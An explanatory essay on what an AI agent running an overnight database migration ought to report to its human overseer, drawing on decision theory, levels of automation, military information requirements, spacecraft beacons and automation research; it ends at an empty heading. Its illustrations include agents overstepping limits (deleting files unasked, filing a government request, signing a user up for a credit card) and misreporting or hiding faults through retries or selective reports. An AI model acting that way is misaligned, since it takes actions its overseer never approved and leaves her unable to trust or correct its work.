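# What AI agents should report to the people who oversee them, and when

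## What kinds of report does an AI agent send?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose an online furniture shop has an agent move its customer database to a new server overnight. The agent copies the tables, compares the copy with the original, changes the settings of every program that reads the database, runs the tests and, towards morning, switches the shop to the new server. The engineer who assigned the job goes home at seven in the evening, but she is still the overseer, the person who answers for the agent's work and can correct, redirect or stop it.

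The agent acts on things outside its own text by making tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request to run a command, open a file or query the database, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. A job like this one might take several hundred tool calls. Everything from the engineer's request to the agent's last message is one run, and the complete record of the run's actions and results is its log. The engineer won't read the whole log, because that would take almost as long as moving the database herself. She therefore depends on someone choosing what to tell her and when. The company that built the agent makes some of these choices in advance, the engineer can make more in her instructions, and the agent makes the rest during the night.

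### Channels

An agent can report to the engineer in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of her attention they take. The final report is listed last only because the agent sends it at the end of the run.

| Channel | In the database run | What it asks of the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Every command and its result | Nothing, until she opens it |
| Live progress display | "Copying table 31 of 48" | A glance, if she is at the screen |
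| Message | A line in the conversation: "Customer table copied" | A moment's reading, when she chooses |
| Notification | Her phone buzzes at 2 a.m. | An interruption |
| Approval request | "May I delete the old copy?" | An interruption and a decision |
| Final report | A summary of the night's work | Perhaps ten minutes' reading, with nothing left to interrupt |

The agent pushes a notification to the engineer, wherever she is. She pulls information from the log or the progress display, where it stays until she looks. An ordinary message is in between, because the agent pushes it into a conversation that she may not open until morning.

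*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) is an early inventory of twelve difficulties that people and tool-using agents have in understanding each other. One example, which covers both push and pull, is an agent buying supplies for a business that finds partway through that an item is out of stock, or that the cheapest store won't ship until next month. Bansal and colleagues write that either the agent alerts the user or the user must be able to follow the purchases effortlessly in real time, and they don't choose between the two. Only the alert helps an overseer who is asleep, and even one who is awake will struggle to follow an agent that takes several steps a second.

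Reports also differ in whether they stop the agent. An approval request makes the agent wait until the overseer permits or refuses the action, while the other channels let it carry on. Waiting delays the work, but if the agent carries on, the action may be over before the overseer has read about it. Whether a report stops the agent is independent of whether it is pushed or pulled. If the two are confused, an agent might stop for permission at 1 a.m. and put its question only in a window on the engineer's office computer. Because the question isn't pushed to her, the agent sits idle until she comes in, and the shop opens on the old server.

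### Status and signal

Status is information about what the agent is doing or how far it has got. A signal is information that could change what the overseer decides or believes about the work. For example, "Copying table 31 of 48" is usually status, while "The copy has 40,000 fewer customers than the original" is almost always a signal.

The same sentence can be status or a signal, depending on the circumstances. If an agent reports at 1 a.m. that "the tests are still running", ten minutes into tests that normally take twenty, that is status, because the engineer would have assumed as much and has nothing to do. At 5:40 a.m., the same sentence may mean that the tests have hung. If the shop opens at six, she has twenty minutes to postpone the switch, so the sentence is now a signal. But if she decided at 5:30 to keep the old server for another day, it is status again, because she has already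 made the decision it would have affected.

So to sort its own messages the agent needs to know something about the reader: what she already expects, and what she can still do. Often it knows neither. Nobody may have told it when the shop opens. (How much a message must be able to change before it deserves an interruption is a further question, which turns on costs and odds.)

People working together do some of this sorting for each other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) lists remarks that help a team but aren't essential to the task. They include appraisals of progress ("I'm running late"), warnings ("Watch your step") and notices of unexpected events ("It has started to rain"). "I'm running late" is more useful than "I'm at the station" because the speaker has already compared her progress with what the listener was counting on. An agent reporting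 on the tests can do the same by adding that they normally take twenty minutes and have now taken seventy.

An agent can mistakenly push status updates and leave signals for the overseer to pull, or it can push everything. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that runs someone's social media accounts and sends an update about every draft, scheduling change and movement in the audience figures. Among dozens of these updates, it mentions a minor change to a scheduled post. The user misses that the post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event, and a backlash follows. This invented example isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows that an overseer can miss a signal even when the agent sends it.

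### What a report is for

Overseers want reports for several reasons, and each has its own deadline.

A request for permission has to come before the action. Bansal and colleagues think an agent should ask before actions that are "expensive" in a broad sense, meaning that they use up resources, can't be reversed, or might go against the user's preferences. It should perhaps take other actions without asking, to spare the user. Their example is an agent that manages storage on a server and deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including project documents the owner had meant to review. In the database run, the corresponding action is deleting the old copy, because a mistake before then wastes only a night's work, while a mistake afterwards may lose the company its customer records. A request before the deletion protects the company only if the engineer reads it and doesn't approve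 it out of habit.

Steering is a looser kind of report, for when the agent has no yes-or-no question to ask but the work has reached a point where the overseer might want to redirect it. In another of Bansal and colleagues' invented examples, an agent gathering data from a website can't find its way around the site and begins to file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets the public demand government records. Nothing has broken, and the user may even be impressed, but most people would want to hear about a formal request to a government agency in their name before it goes out. A short message while the agent is drafting would be enough.

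A warning concerns something that is going wrong or is about to. Suppose the new server's disk will fill up before the copying ends. The engineer can add space if the agent tells her at midnight, but by seven in the morning the copying will have failed and she can only learn why. Warning and steering overlap, and a single message can do both.

An agent also reports on finished work, and has to state whether it reached the goal and what else it changed on the way. The first can be hard to establish. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that produces a hundred-page literature survey. The survey may contain invented facts and references, so checking that it does what the user wanted takes considerable effort, and the user learns very little from the word "done". They suggest that the agent give an overview, let the user look into the details of what it did, and tie its claims to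 primary sources. Their example of a side effect is an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better fare. Mentioning the card in the final report is accurate but late, and they note that the agent should report some side effects before it acts.

The remaining purpose is to show that the agent is still running. If the engineer hears nothing until morning, the agent may have worked without trouble or it may have crashed at eleven. A heartbeat, a regular message whose only content is that the sender is still working, lets her tell the two apart. Each heartbeat is a minimal status report, and a missing one serves as a signal even if the agent can no longer send anything.

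### The scale of 1978

Engineers were sorting machines by how much they tell people long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, at a time when fully autonomous robots were out of reach. They proposed that a person should hand tasks to a computer and then monitor it, which engineers call supervisory control. They also described ten levels between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to the machine.

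The scale is best known in a shortened form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and that Johnson and colleagues adapt. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves". At level 6 the person gets "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The next levels differ only in the reporting:

- Level 7: the computer "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human".
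- Level 8: it informs the human "only if asked".
- Level 9: it informs the human "only if it, the computer, decides to".

At level 10 the machine acts "ignoring the human". In present terms, level 5 is a request for approval, level 7 is a report the machine always sends, level 8 is information the person has to ask for, and level 9 is a report the machine sends only if it selects to. The machine does the whole task at each level from 7 to 9, but as the level rises the person loses the guarantee of hearing about it.

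The shortened list leaves out much of the original. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original was a three-page table with separate columns for what the person does and what the computer does, and "tell" was one of its basic functions, along with others such as selecting an action and starting it. Its title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". An agent's run contains hundreds of steps, and the same agent can be at level 5 for deleting the old database, level 8 for copying tables and level 9 for a failed test, so it makes little sense to ask which level the whole run is at.

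Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels rank machines by how much power they hold. A machine that only gathers options ranks below one that chooses among them, but if it can filter the options and the person has no other way of finding out what they are, it isn't obvious who holds the power. Similarly, an overseer who sees only what the agent selects is deciding within limits set by the agent, even if she formally makes every decision. They also find a gap at level 6, where the machine informs people in time to stop an action. This implies that people are watching and requires a way to stop the machine, but the table contains no stop function. An agent that announces at 3 a.m. that it will switch servers in ten minutes unless someone objects has the same weakness.

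In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the levels of automation as an answer to the belief that a system is either automated or not, and adds that they were not meant as design guidance in the original paper. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman argues that a single line from human to machine control can only represent cases where more automation brings less human control. He proposes treating human control and automation as separate dimensions and aiming for high levels of both. A modest example is an agent that moves the database on its own but needs the engineer's approval to delete the original.

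### Longer runs

Hardly any of this arises with a chatbot that answers in seconds, because the answer is the report and the person is there to read it. Runs have become much longer. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes agents as increasingly capable of working "for hours or days at a time". This is a claim about what agents can do, from a company that builds them, not a measurement of how long people leave them running. But even a run of hours is long enough for the database job, and it changes what an overseer can do. People usually work with a language model by trying a request, looking at the result and adjusting the request. As Petridis and colleagues point out, this breaks down when the result arrives hours or days later, so users have to foresee ambiguities and errors and write their instructions to avoid them.

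Some people include reporting rules in the instructions they write for an AI agent. In one study, 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, drafted instructions for the same long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. One participant, who assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead", added a check-in policy only to the AI's version. The agent was to report at least once a day on the most interesting things it had learned, anything it was stuck on, its plan for the next day, any change in its thinking, and something that would spark new thinking in the reader. If it was ever uncertain, it was to get in touch at once.

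That policy combines a scheduled report with one triggered by an event, and of the five daily items, only the plan for tomorrow is clearly a status update. The participants wrote their instructions from experience with agents but didn't run them, so the study shows what people want from an agent's reports, not whether they would get it. This participant's policy is demanding because an agent would have to notice when it was uncertain and know what another person would find interesting.

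## What makes something worth telling the overseer?

A message from an agent costs the overseer some time, and it repays her only if she does something differently because of it. The value-of-information test compares the two. The agent should send a message when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the message changes the overseer's decision, L is the loss that the changed decision would avoid, and c is the cost of reading the message. All the costs have to be in one unit, such as minutes of her time.

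The chance p that a report changes something can be low even when a fault is certain. Suppose the agent moving the furniture shop's database notices that the new server's clock is an hour slow, but the engineer always resets the clock before a new server goes live. Telling her about it changes nothing, so p is close to zero. It is also close to zero for a message that she reads too late to act on.

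### Horvitz's threshold

The reasoning comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies it to software assistants. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls the paper the foundational framework for systems that act without waiting for a command. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built his account around LookOut, a program that worked alongside the Outlook email software. LookOut had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opened an email, it estimated from the text how likely she was to want an appointment made. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

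Leaving out the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the service or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, or utility, between zero and one. If p is the probability that she wants the service, the expected values are

- acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- not acting: p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

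Plotted against p, these are two straight lines that cross at a threshold Horvitz calls p\*. The program should act when p is above this threshold and otherwise leave her alone. Setting the two expressions equal gives p\* = C / (B + C), where B is what she gains from a service she wants and C is what she loses from one she doesn't. If she loses one unit from a needless calendar window and gains four from a welcome one, the program should act once p passes 20%.

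The test for messages is the special case in which "acting" means sending a message, and the message is "wanted" if it would change her decision. A useful message leaves her better off by L − c, because she avoids the loss but still has to read it, while a useless one leaves her worse off by c. The threshold is then c / L, which is equivalent to the test above.

Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the user's circumstances. The more deeply she is concentrating on something else, the worse an unwanted action is for her, and the surer the program should be before it acts. If she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse for her, so the threshold falls. An agent that used one fixed threshold would therefore send too much while its overseer was concentrating, or too little when she was rushed.

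He then adds the option of asking. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but if the user does want the service, asking first is a little worse than acting immediately. The program therefore has two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the higher one. An approval request is likewise most useful when the agent is unsure whether the overseer wants a step, and least useful when the answer is obvious.

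### A worked example

Suppose the agent plans to delete a folder of old product photographs overnight to free disk space. There is a 10% chance that the engineer wants to keep them, and restoring them from a backup would take 120 minutes. Telling her first saves an expected 0.10 × 120 = 12 minutes, provided that she reads the message in time to stop the deletion. Reading and answering takes her 5 minutes, so the agent should tell her. The same holds whenever the chance that she wants the photographs is above 5/120, or about 4%.

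The agent is also about to run a routine set of tests. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that hearing about this would change the overseer's decision, with the same 120 minutes at stake. The message is then worth 0.12 minutes, or about seven seconds, so it isn't worth sending even if she could read it in ten seconds.

A message may also affect how she treats later ones, which the calculation so far ignores. Suppose each extra message lowers the chance that she reads a later warning by 0.001, and that warning is about a loss of 10,000 minutes, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. The message about the photographs then adds an expected loss of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 minutes. This brings its total expected loss to 15 minutes, while its value is still 12, so the first conclusion is reversed and the agent should delete the folder without telling her.

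That reversal depends on how much one extra message lowers the chance that the engineer reads a later warning, which nobody knows. If the drop is less than 0.0007, the agent should still send the message. To tell a 90% chance of reading a warning from an 89.9% chance, a researcher would need to observe more than a million warnings under each condition. It would be much easier to compare people who had received a hundred extra messages with people who hadn't, but dividing the difference by a hundred assumes that every message did the same harm. A message that saves the engineer's photographs might make her read the next one more carefully. The calculation also assumes that the grave warning will come. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it will, the expected loss falls to 2 minutes and the message is worth sending. Research on alarms supports the direction of the effect but doesn't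 provide a figure for this calculation.

The uncertain term decides only the middling cases. If the agent were about to delete the only copy of the customer records, even a 1% chance of a 10,000-minute mistake would make a message worth 100 minutes, far more than the 15 it uses up. The message about routine tests isn't worth sending even if that term is zero. For cases in between, like the photographs, the agent can often reduce the possible loss instead. If it moves the folder to another disk for a week, the engineer can get it back in a minute, so there is very little left to warn her about. Horvitz similarly recommends that a program unsure of what the user wants should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly, which spares the user the work of undoing a bad guess.

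### Categories in place of estimates

One objection is that an agent can't estimate these quantities. The 10% chance that the engineer wanted her photographs was made up, and an agent's own figure might be little better. LookOut only had to estimate the probability that its user had one kind of goal, and it could learn from labelled examples and gather more as it watched the user. An agent moving a database takes hundreds of different steps, many of which it has never taken for this overseer.

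The professionals whom Petridis and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts. They didn't trust current AI systems to infer what a person meant or to decide which tasks mattered most, and one expected an AI faced with an ambiguity to "pick one [direction] and go all in on it". These are the impressions of experienced users, and they don't establish how good agents' estimates are.

In reply to part of the objection, Horvitz notes that a system need not calculate expected values itself, because designers or users can set the thresholds directly. LookOut let its users enter one probability threshold for asking and another for acting. People who set thresholds this way still weigh benefits against drawbacks, but they do it once, in advance, and without a written calculation.

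A further step is to fix categories in advance by working out which kinds of event usually pass the test. The agent then only has to recognise them. Seven categories follow from the terms of the test.

| Event | In the database run | Why it usually passes |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible step ahead | The agent is about to delete the original database | Nobody can repair a mistake afterwards, so the loss is large |
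| A changed plan | The copying will take two nights instead of one | The engineer has arranged other work around the first plan |
| A failed assumption | The warehouse turns out to add orders at night, while the agent is copying | She approved the method because she thought the data would stand still |
| A block | The new server rejects the agent's password | Only she can supply another, and the work waits until she does |
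| Work outside the agreed scope | The agent rewrites part of the payment program to suit the new server | She has had no chance to judge the change |
| An unexpected side effect | A test sends order confirmations to 300 real customers | Someone may need to apologise before the customers complain |
| A skipped check | The agent counts the rows in each table but doesn't compare their contents | She will otherwise trust the copy more than she should |

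An irreversible step passes mainly because L is large. Several others pass because p is large. In those cases, the engineer is making decisions based on an outdated understanding of the work, so correcting it has a good chance of changing one of those decisions.

About half of the participants in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote conditions of this sort into their instructions for an AI. A researcher planning a literature review, for example, told the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before searching. Petridis and colleagues suggest that future agents could propose such conditions at the start of a job. An agent might offer to check in when it finishes an outline, or when it finds highly relevant papers that haven't been formally published and doesn't know whether to include them. They describe this as a hypothesis for designers and haven't built or tested it.

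Categories still require judgement, and some leave much more of it to the agent than others. Ordinary software can detect a command that deletes a database. A failed assumption is much harder for an agent to notice, because it may never have noticed making the assumption. A category can also be too broad. An agent may create and delete hundreds of temporary files in a night, and each deletion is literally irreversible. The engineer can narrow the rule by telling the agent to ask only before deleting files it didn't create during the run. The agent can check that condition against its log without estimating how much she values each file.

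### What commanders ask to be told

Military headquarters face the same problem with human staff. The American armed forces address it formally through a commander's critical information requirements, which are what the commander has named as critical to making timely decisions. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide to good practice in military headquarters, divides them into questions about the adversary and the surroundings, and questions about the commander's own forces. Staff officers propose the questions and the commander approves them.

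*Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024) recommends working backwards from decisions. The staff list the decisions the commander may have to make, then ask what she would need to know for each. In its simplest form, the result is a sentence with an "if" part about the adversary or the surroundings, an "and" part about the commander's own forces, and a "then" part that gives the decision. The engineer could do this for the switch to the new server: if few customers are ordering, and the copy has passed a full comparison, and the old server is still available as a fallback, then switch. She now knows what the agent has to tell her before six o'clock. The decision doesn't depend on how many tables the agent has copied by 2 a.m., so she can leave that number out of what she asks for.

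Delegating a decision should also shorten the list. Joint Staff J7 warns that senior commanders who keep an information requirement after handing the decision to a subordinate add needless reports and slow the subordinate down. Likewise, an engineer who lets the agent choose the order in which it copies the tables shouldn't require a message every time the order changes.

Some events deserve an urgent report even though the commander has nothing to decide. Headquarters cover these with separate "wake-up criteria" and serious incident reports. One sample list in the guide includes the death or serious injury of a detainee and any incident that may create bad publicity. Such events may lead only to a report to a higher headquarters or a statement to the press. Bolton and Prescott complain that staffs often confuse these notifications with critical information requirements. The distinction is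 useful for agents too, because a list based only on upcoming decisions would leave out the 300 mistaken emails. Joint Staff J7 also advise commands to specify who must be told, how soon, and whether an email is enough or someone has to telephone.

The weakness of any such list is that someone has to write it before the work starts. *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025) describes an exercise in which the US Army's 1st Armored Division planned to win by moving fast. A difficult river crossing gave the enemy time to organise a defence, and the division changed to a slower, more deliberate approach. But it didn't revise its list of questions about its own forces until after a review halfway through the exercise. Salerno, who served on the division's staff, writes that this created a blind spot in both planning and execution. An agent that changes its plan can create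 the same problem, so when it reports the change it should also ask whether the overseer's list still fits.

Even a current list can't include what nobody has imagined. In *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, Honorato and McConnell discuss what the US Army calls exceptional information, which would have answered one of the commander's critical requirements if anyone had foreseen the need to ask. In 1862, during the American Civil War, Union soldiers found a lost copy of orders from Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, that revealed his army's movements. Honorato and McConnell argue that the Union commander, George McClellan, failed to recognise what he had. McClellan took six hours to adjust his army's movements and may have lost the chance of a more decisive victory.

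An overseer's list therefore needs a final item for anything else she would want to know. The agent has to decide what that item covers, and it may judge badly or selectively. The military writers base their advice on what officers saw in exercises and headquarters. They don't compare the decisions of commands with and without such lists, so their work is better evidence of how lists go wrong than of how much they help.

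### Hard cases

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives an unreliable answer. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the switch will expose customers' home addresses to the public, and that dealing with the exposure would take a million minutes of work. A warning is then worth 100 minutes. If the true chance is one in a million, it is worth one minute, and neither the agent nor the engineer can tell the two probabilities apart. An agent could also name dozens of remote disasters for any run, and she accepted most of those risks when she assigned the job. A better test is whether the agent has found evidence that raises the risk above what she accepted, and whether she can still do something about it. If the agent finds that the new server accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, it should tell her before the switch. The two should discuss the general possibility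 of a data breach before the run begins.

A shortcut that turned out well is still worth reporting, even though there is no loss left to avoid, because the engineer has to decide whether to allow it next time. Suppose the agent only counted the rows, and a full comparison the next day finds no errors. That one good result is weak evidence that the shortcut is safe. If counting rows misses a serious fault on one night in twenty, the other nineteen nights still end well. Similarly, the sample incident list in Joint Staff J7's guide calls for an immediate report of any accidental discharge of a weapon, without requiring that anybody was hurt. Once the full comparison has found no errors, the agent can wait until its final report to mention the shortcut, since the engineer won't need the information until she assigns the next job.

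Other facts require no repair but should still lower the overseer's trust in the agent. At 2 a.m. the agent discovers that its earlier message, "All tables match", was worthless because it had compared the old database with itself. It repeats the comparison properly and everything does match, so the engineer has nothing to fix. But the mistake gives her a reason to doubt the agent's other checks, and if she knows about it, she may spend an hour in the morning repeating the most important ones. The mistake is worth reporting because of those repeated checks and whatever they might find. An agent that reported only faults still in the database would omit it.

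The last difficult case is an overseer who worries about a step that nearly always goes well. The engineer once lost a shop's gift-card balances in a move like this one, and she wants to hear as soon as the agent has copied that table. For most overseers the message would be only a status update. But Horvitz's framework uses the user's own valuation of each outcome, and LookOut let people enter theirs. The Army manual that Salerno quotes likewise describes a critical information requirement as "applicable only to the commander who specifies it". Without the message, her worry would also lead her to log in several times during the evening to check, so a line that takes a few seconds to read could save her half an hour, even if the gift cards were never in danger.

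## What is routine status good for?

Most status updates aren't worth the time they take to read under the value-of-information test, which is based only on what each message alone could change. But some of the value of status updates comes from their pattern, as when an expected heartbeat doesn't arrive. Routine updates can also make a wait easier to bear, and they may help a person take over when something fails.

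### What silence can mean

Suppose the engineer has told the agent to contact her only about problems, and by midnight she has heard nothing. The run may be going smoothly, or the agent may have crashed. It may also have sent a warning that never reached her phone, or still be working on a copy without noticing that the copy has gone wrong. She would log in for any of these except the smooth run, but she can't tell from the silence which one has happened.

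She can use heartbeats to rule out a crash without reading them. The agent can send them to a monitoring program on another machine, and the program notifies her only when one doesn't arrive on time. If the program ran on the same machine as the agent, one power cut could stop both, and she wouldn't be notified.

Someone has to decide how late a heartbeat can be before the program alerts the engineer. If the agent sends one every 15 minutes and the program allows five minutes' grace, the engineer hears of a crash within 20 minutes. But networks sometimes lose messages, and if one heartbeat in a hundred goes missing by chance, a ten-hour night with 40 heartbeats has a 33% chance of at least one needless alert. Waiting for two misses in a row cuts that chance to about 0.4%, as long as the losses are independent, but lengthens the longest delay to 35 minutes. That delay is acceptable for most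 of the night, but not at 5:40, when the shop is about to open.

A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is running. If a timer in the surrounding software sends it, the heartbeats will continue while the agent repeats one failed command two hundred times. Tying each heartbeat to finished work, such as the number of rows copied so far, would expose the loop but wouldn't show whether the work was correct. The agent that compared the old database with itself would have sent normal heartbeats all night. Finding a problem the agent hasn't noticed requires a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

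### The tones of Deep Space 1

NASA tested a more informative kind of heartbeat on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to try out new technologies. Spacecraft normally send down large amounts of engineering data, or telemetry, for people on the ground to examine. This takes hours of staff time and of transmission to large antennas that many missions share. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, describes an alternative in which the spacecraft assesses its own condition and sends one of four radio tones to indicate how urgently the ground should collect its data.

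| Tone | Meaning | Counterpart in the database run |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | The copying is on schedule |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened, such as a device resetting itself | The agent lost its connection and restored it |
| Important | Without contact within a certain time, the spacecraft may deteriorate or lose data | The new disk will be full by 4 a.m. |
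| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft can't recover alone | The old database is damaged and the agent can't repair it |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault has stopped the tone | No heartbeat arrives |

A small antenna can pick up a tone, and a listening session takes half an hour or less. DeCoste and colleagues regard the tone as a command from the spacecraft to the ground. They warn against thinking of it as a little telemetry, because it is then easy to argue that a little more would be better.

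Other software on board prepared what people would see when they did make contact. When a sensor crossed a limit, the software saved detailed readings from that sensor and related ones around the time of the event. Between these detailed records, it saved occasional snapshots of all the sensors. The spacecraft would send an overview of events first, then the detailed readings, then the routine snapshots.

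Between January and April 1999 the spacecraft sent all four tones on command, and equipment on the ground detected them. In three further tests the on-board software set the tone, and the engineer listening for it didn't know which to expect. All three tests succeeded, but the tone was "interesting" every time. The team never switched on the software that would have sent the urgent tone in a real emergency.

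Some sessions went badly for reasons that had nothing to do with the spacecraft's health. Wind stopped the ground antenna, the team predicted the wrong radio frequency, and once the spacecraft began transmitting before it had risen above the station's horizon. A team relying on the tones could have mistaken any of these problems for a sign that the spacecraft was in trouble.

The summaries needed more correction. Several sensors went into alarm soon after the team first switched the software on, because the team had set many limits in different units from the stored data. Then a software error turned out to be converting readings above 127 into negative numbers. Other alarms were accurate but useless. Temperatures fell as the probe moved away from the Sun, and turning it to take navigation pictures pushed temperature and power readings outside their normal ranges, as the engineers expected.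 The team began adjusting the limits to match what the spacecraft was doing at the time. An agent that reports "all normal" also depends on somebody's description of normal, which will probably be wrong at first.

DeCoste and colleagues projected that the tones would save 30 hours of antenna time and $18,248 every four weeks in the extended mission, before counting any savings in staff. But the main mission never ran on the tones, and the flight team didn't depend on the summaries to judge the spacecraft's condition. While the tests were under way, IT World Canada quoted the deputy mission manager, Marc Rayman, as saying "we haven't yet relied on it". The experiment is good evidence that the signalling works, but much weaker evidence that people can safely stop looking at the data.

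Status that takes few resources to send can also be sent often. Deep Space 1's engine pushed gently for long periods, and the probe would miss its target if the engine were off for more than a few weeks. With one telemetry session a week, an engine that stopped just after a session could stay off for a week before anyone knew. DeCoste and colleagues estimated that sending tones between sessions could shorten that delay to a few days.

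They also describe a plan for a space telescope, SIRTF, that would use a single tone meaning "help". The telescope would have to interrupt its observations to send anything, so it would transmit only if it had a problem. Ground controllers already planned to make contact every 12 hours, and listening for the tone every two hours would reveal many faults sooner. But if they heard nothing, they could not tell whether the telescope was healthy or unable to transmit until the next scheduled contact.

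Some airliners are designed with a "dark cockpit", in which the overhead panel shows no lights when every system is set normally for flight, so any light that comes on stands out. Pilots can rely on a dark panel because their instruments show speed, height and engine power throughout the flight, and a test button lights every lamp to reveal a dead one. The sleeping engineer has no such evidence, so an agent that sends her only exception reports needs to send a heartbeat as well.

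### Waiting

Status affects how a wait feels to someone who is awake and waiting. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People could prefer a site that kept them waiting to one that returned identical results instantly, if the slower site showed signs of effort. Buell and Norton's explanation is that people who see effort made on their behalf feel they owe something in return, and so value the service more.

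This should worry an overseer a little, because the results were identical and the extra appreciation therefore had nothing to do with their quality. An engineer who has watched 48 tables scroll past may likewise think better of a copy that nobody has checked. But Agile Brand Guide's *Labor illusion*, a marketing reference page, reports that when the dating site offered an unsuitable match, seeing its effort made people even less happy with it.

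Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with an AI agent in a mock-up of a car, described in *What Are You Doing?*. They recruited 45 people from a car company, who each read eight requests to a voice assistant. One request was to navigate to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%. For half the requests, the assistant acknowledged the request with a click and a line on the screen, then stayed silent until it had the full answer. For the other half, it gave a spoken and visual update about every five seconds, reporting, for example, that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts, had found his address, or was checking the battery. The requests took 26 or 45 seconds in both versions. Participants made half of their requests while sitting in the car with nothing else to do, and half while using a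 mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane.

The updates made the assistant seem faster although it took exactly as long. On a seven-point scale, the average speed rating for shorter requests was 5.19 with updates and 4.10 without them. For longer requests, it was 4.97 with updates and 3.62 without. Kirmayr and colleagues report effects as Cohen's d_z, which compares the average difference between a person's ratings of the two versions with how much that difference varies from person to person. It was 1.01 for perceived speed, a large effect, 0.54 for user experience and 0.38 for trust. Reported workload fell slightly (−0.26), mainly because people were less frustrated, although the researchers had expected the updates to increase it. One participant said that the same information was harder to absorb when it came all at once.

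All of these are ratings of how the assistant felt to use. Kirmayr and colleagues scripted every response, and they didn't measure whether updates helped anyone catch a mistake. Trust rose although the assistant was no more reliable with updates than without, so the rise doesn't show that people judged it more accurately. They also didn't test updates that said only "working on it". They argue from earlier research that updates need content, because an acknowledgement shows that the system heard the request but not whether it understood, which a result does show. That seems right for the Bergheim request, because a driver who meant a different Bergheim could object after ten seconds, before the route was ready.

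In interviews, participants wanted a lot of detail from a new assistant and less once it had proved reliable, except when a request was unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky. One participant was happy to let the assistant pick the quicker McDonald's, while another pointed out that "a lot can go wrong" with emails. Participants disagreed about updates during music or conversation, and many wanted a way to mute them. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to tasks that take up to about a minute. They expect that constant updates over many minutes would overwhelm people, so their study gives little support for sending the engineer progress reports all night.

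### Taking over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives a more serious reason to keep people informed. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to step in when the automation failed. To step in well, the operator needs a mental picture of the plant's current state. That picture consists less of raw readings than of the predictions and decisions the operator has made from them, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has only minimal information to go on.

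The engineer would be in that position if her phone woke her at 3 a.m. because the new server had rejected the payment tables. She wouldn't know which tables were finished, what the agent had changed to work around earlier problems, or whether the old server could still take orders.

Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is beyond control. An agent can similarly hide a fault by retrying each failed copy until one succeeds. It may have no exception to report, but if its routine updates included the number of retries, the engineer could see that number climb from two per table to thirty.

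Yet Bainbridge also gives reasons to doubt that more status reports would keep people ready. She cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them write readings in a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied automation using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, a weak grasp of what was going on. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. If they are right, an engineer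 who only reads updates may be little better prepared than one who gets none. It might help her more to make a real decision during the evening, such as whether to continue with a slower but safer way of copying.

Updates also differ in how much they help a person build the picture Bainbridge describes. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out a model of what an agent should show the people working with it. It has three levels:

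- Level 1 covers current actions and plans: "Copying table 31 of 48; tests come next."
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind them: "The order tables come last because customers are still buying."
- Level 3 covers expected outcomes: "Copying should end at 3:30, which leaves two hours for tests."

A progress bar gives only level 1 information. With a level 3 update, the engineer doesn't have to work out whether reaching table 31 at 1 a.m. is early or late, and if the forecast slips to 5:15, she can see that the job is running behind. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a later paper on the model, reports that in simulations of two systems, people performed their tasks better when the agents were more transparent. Those people were working alongside the agents, so the finding may not apply to someone who checks in once a night.

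### Does anyone look?

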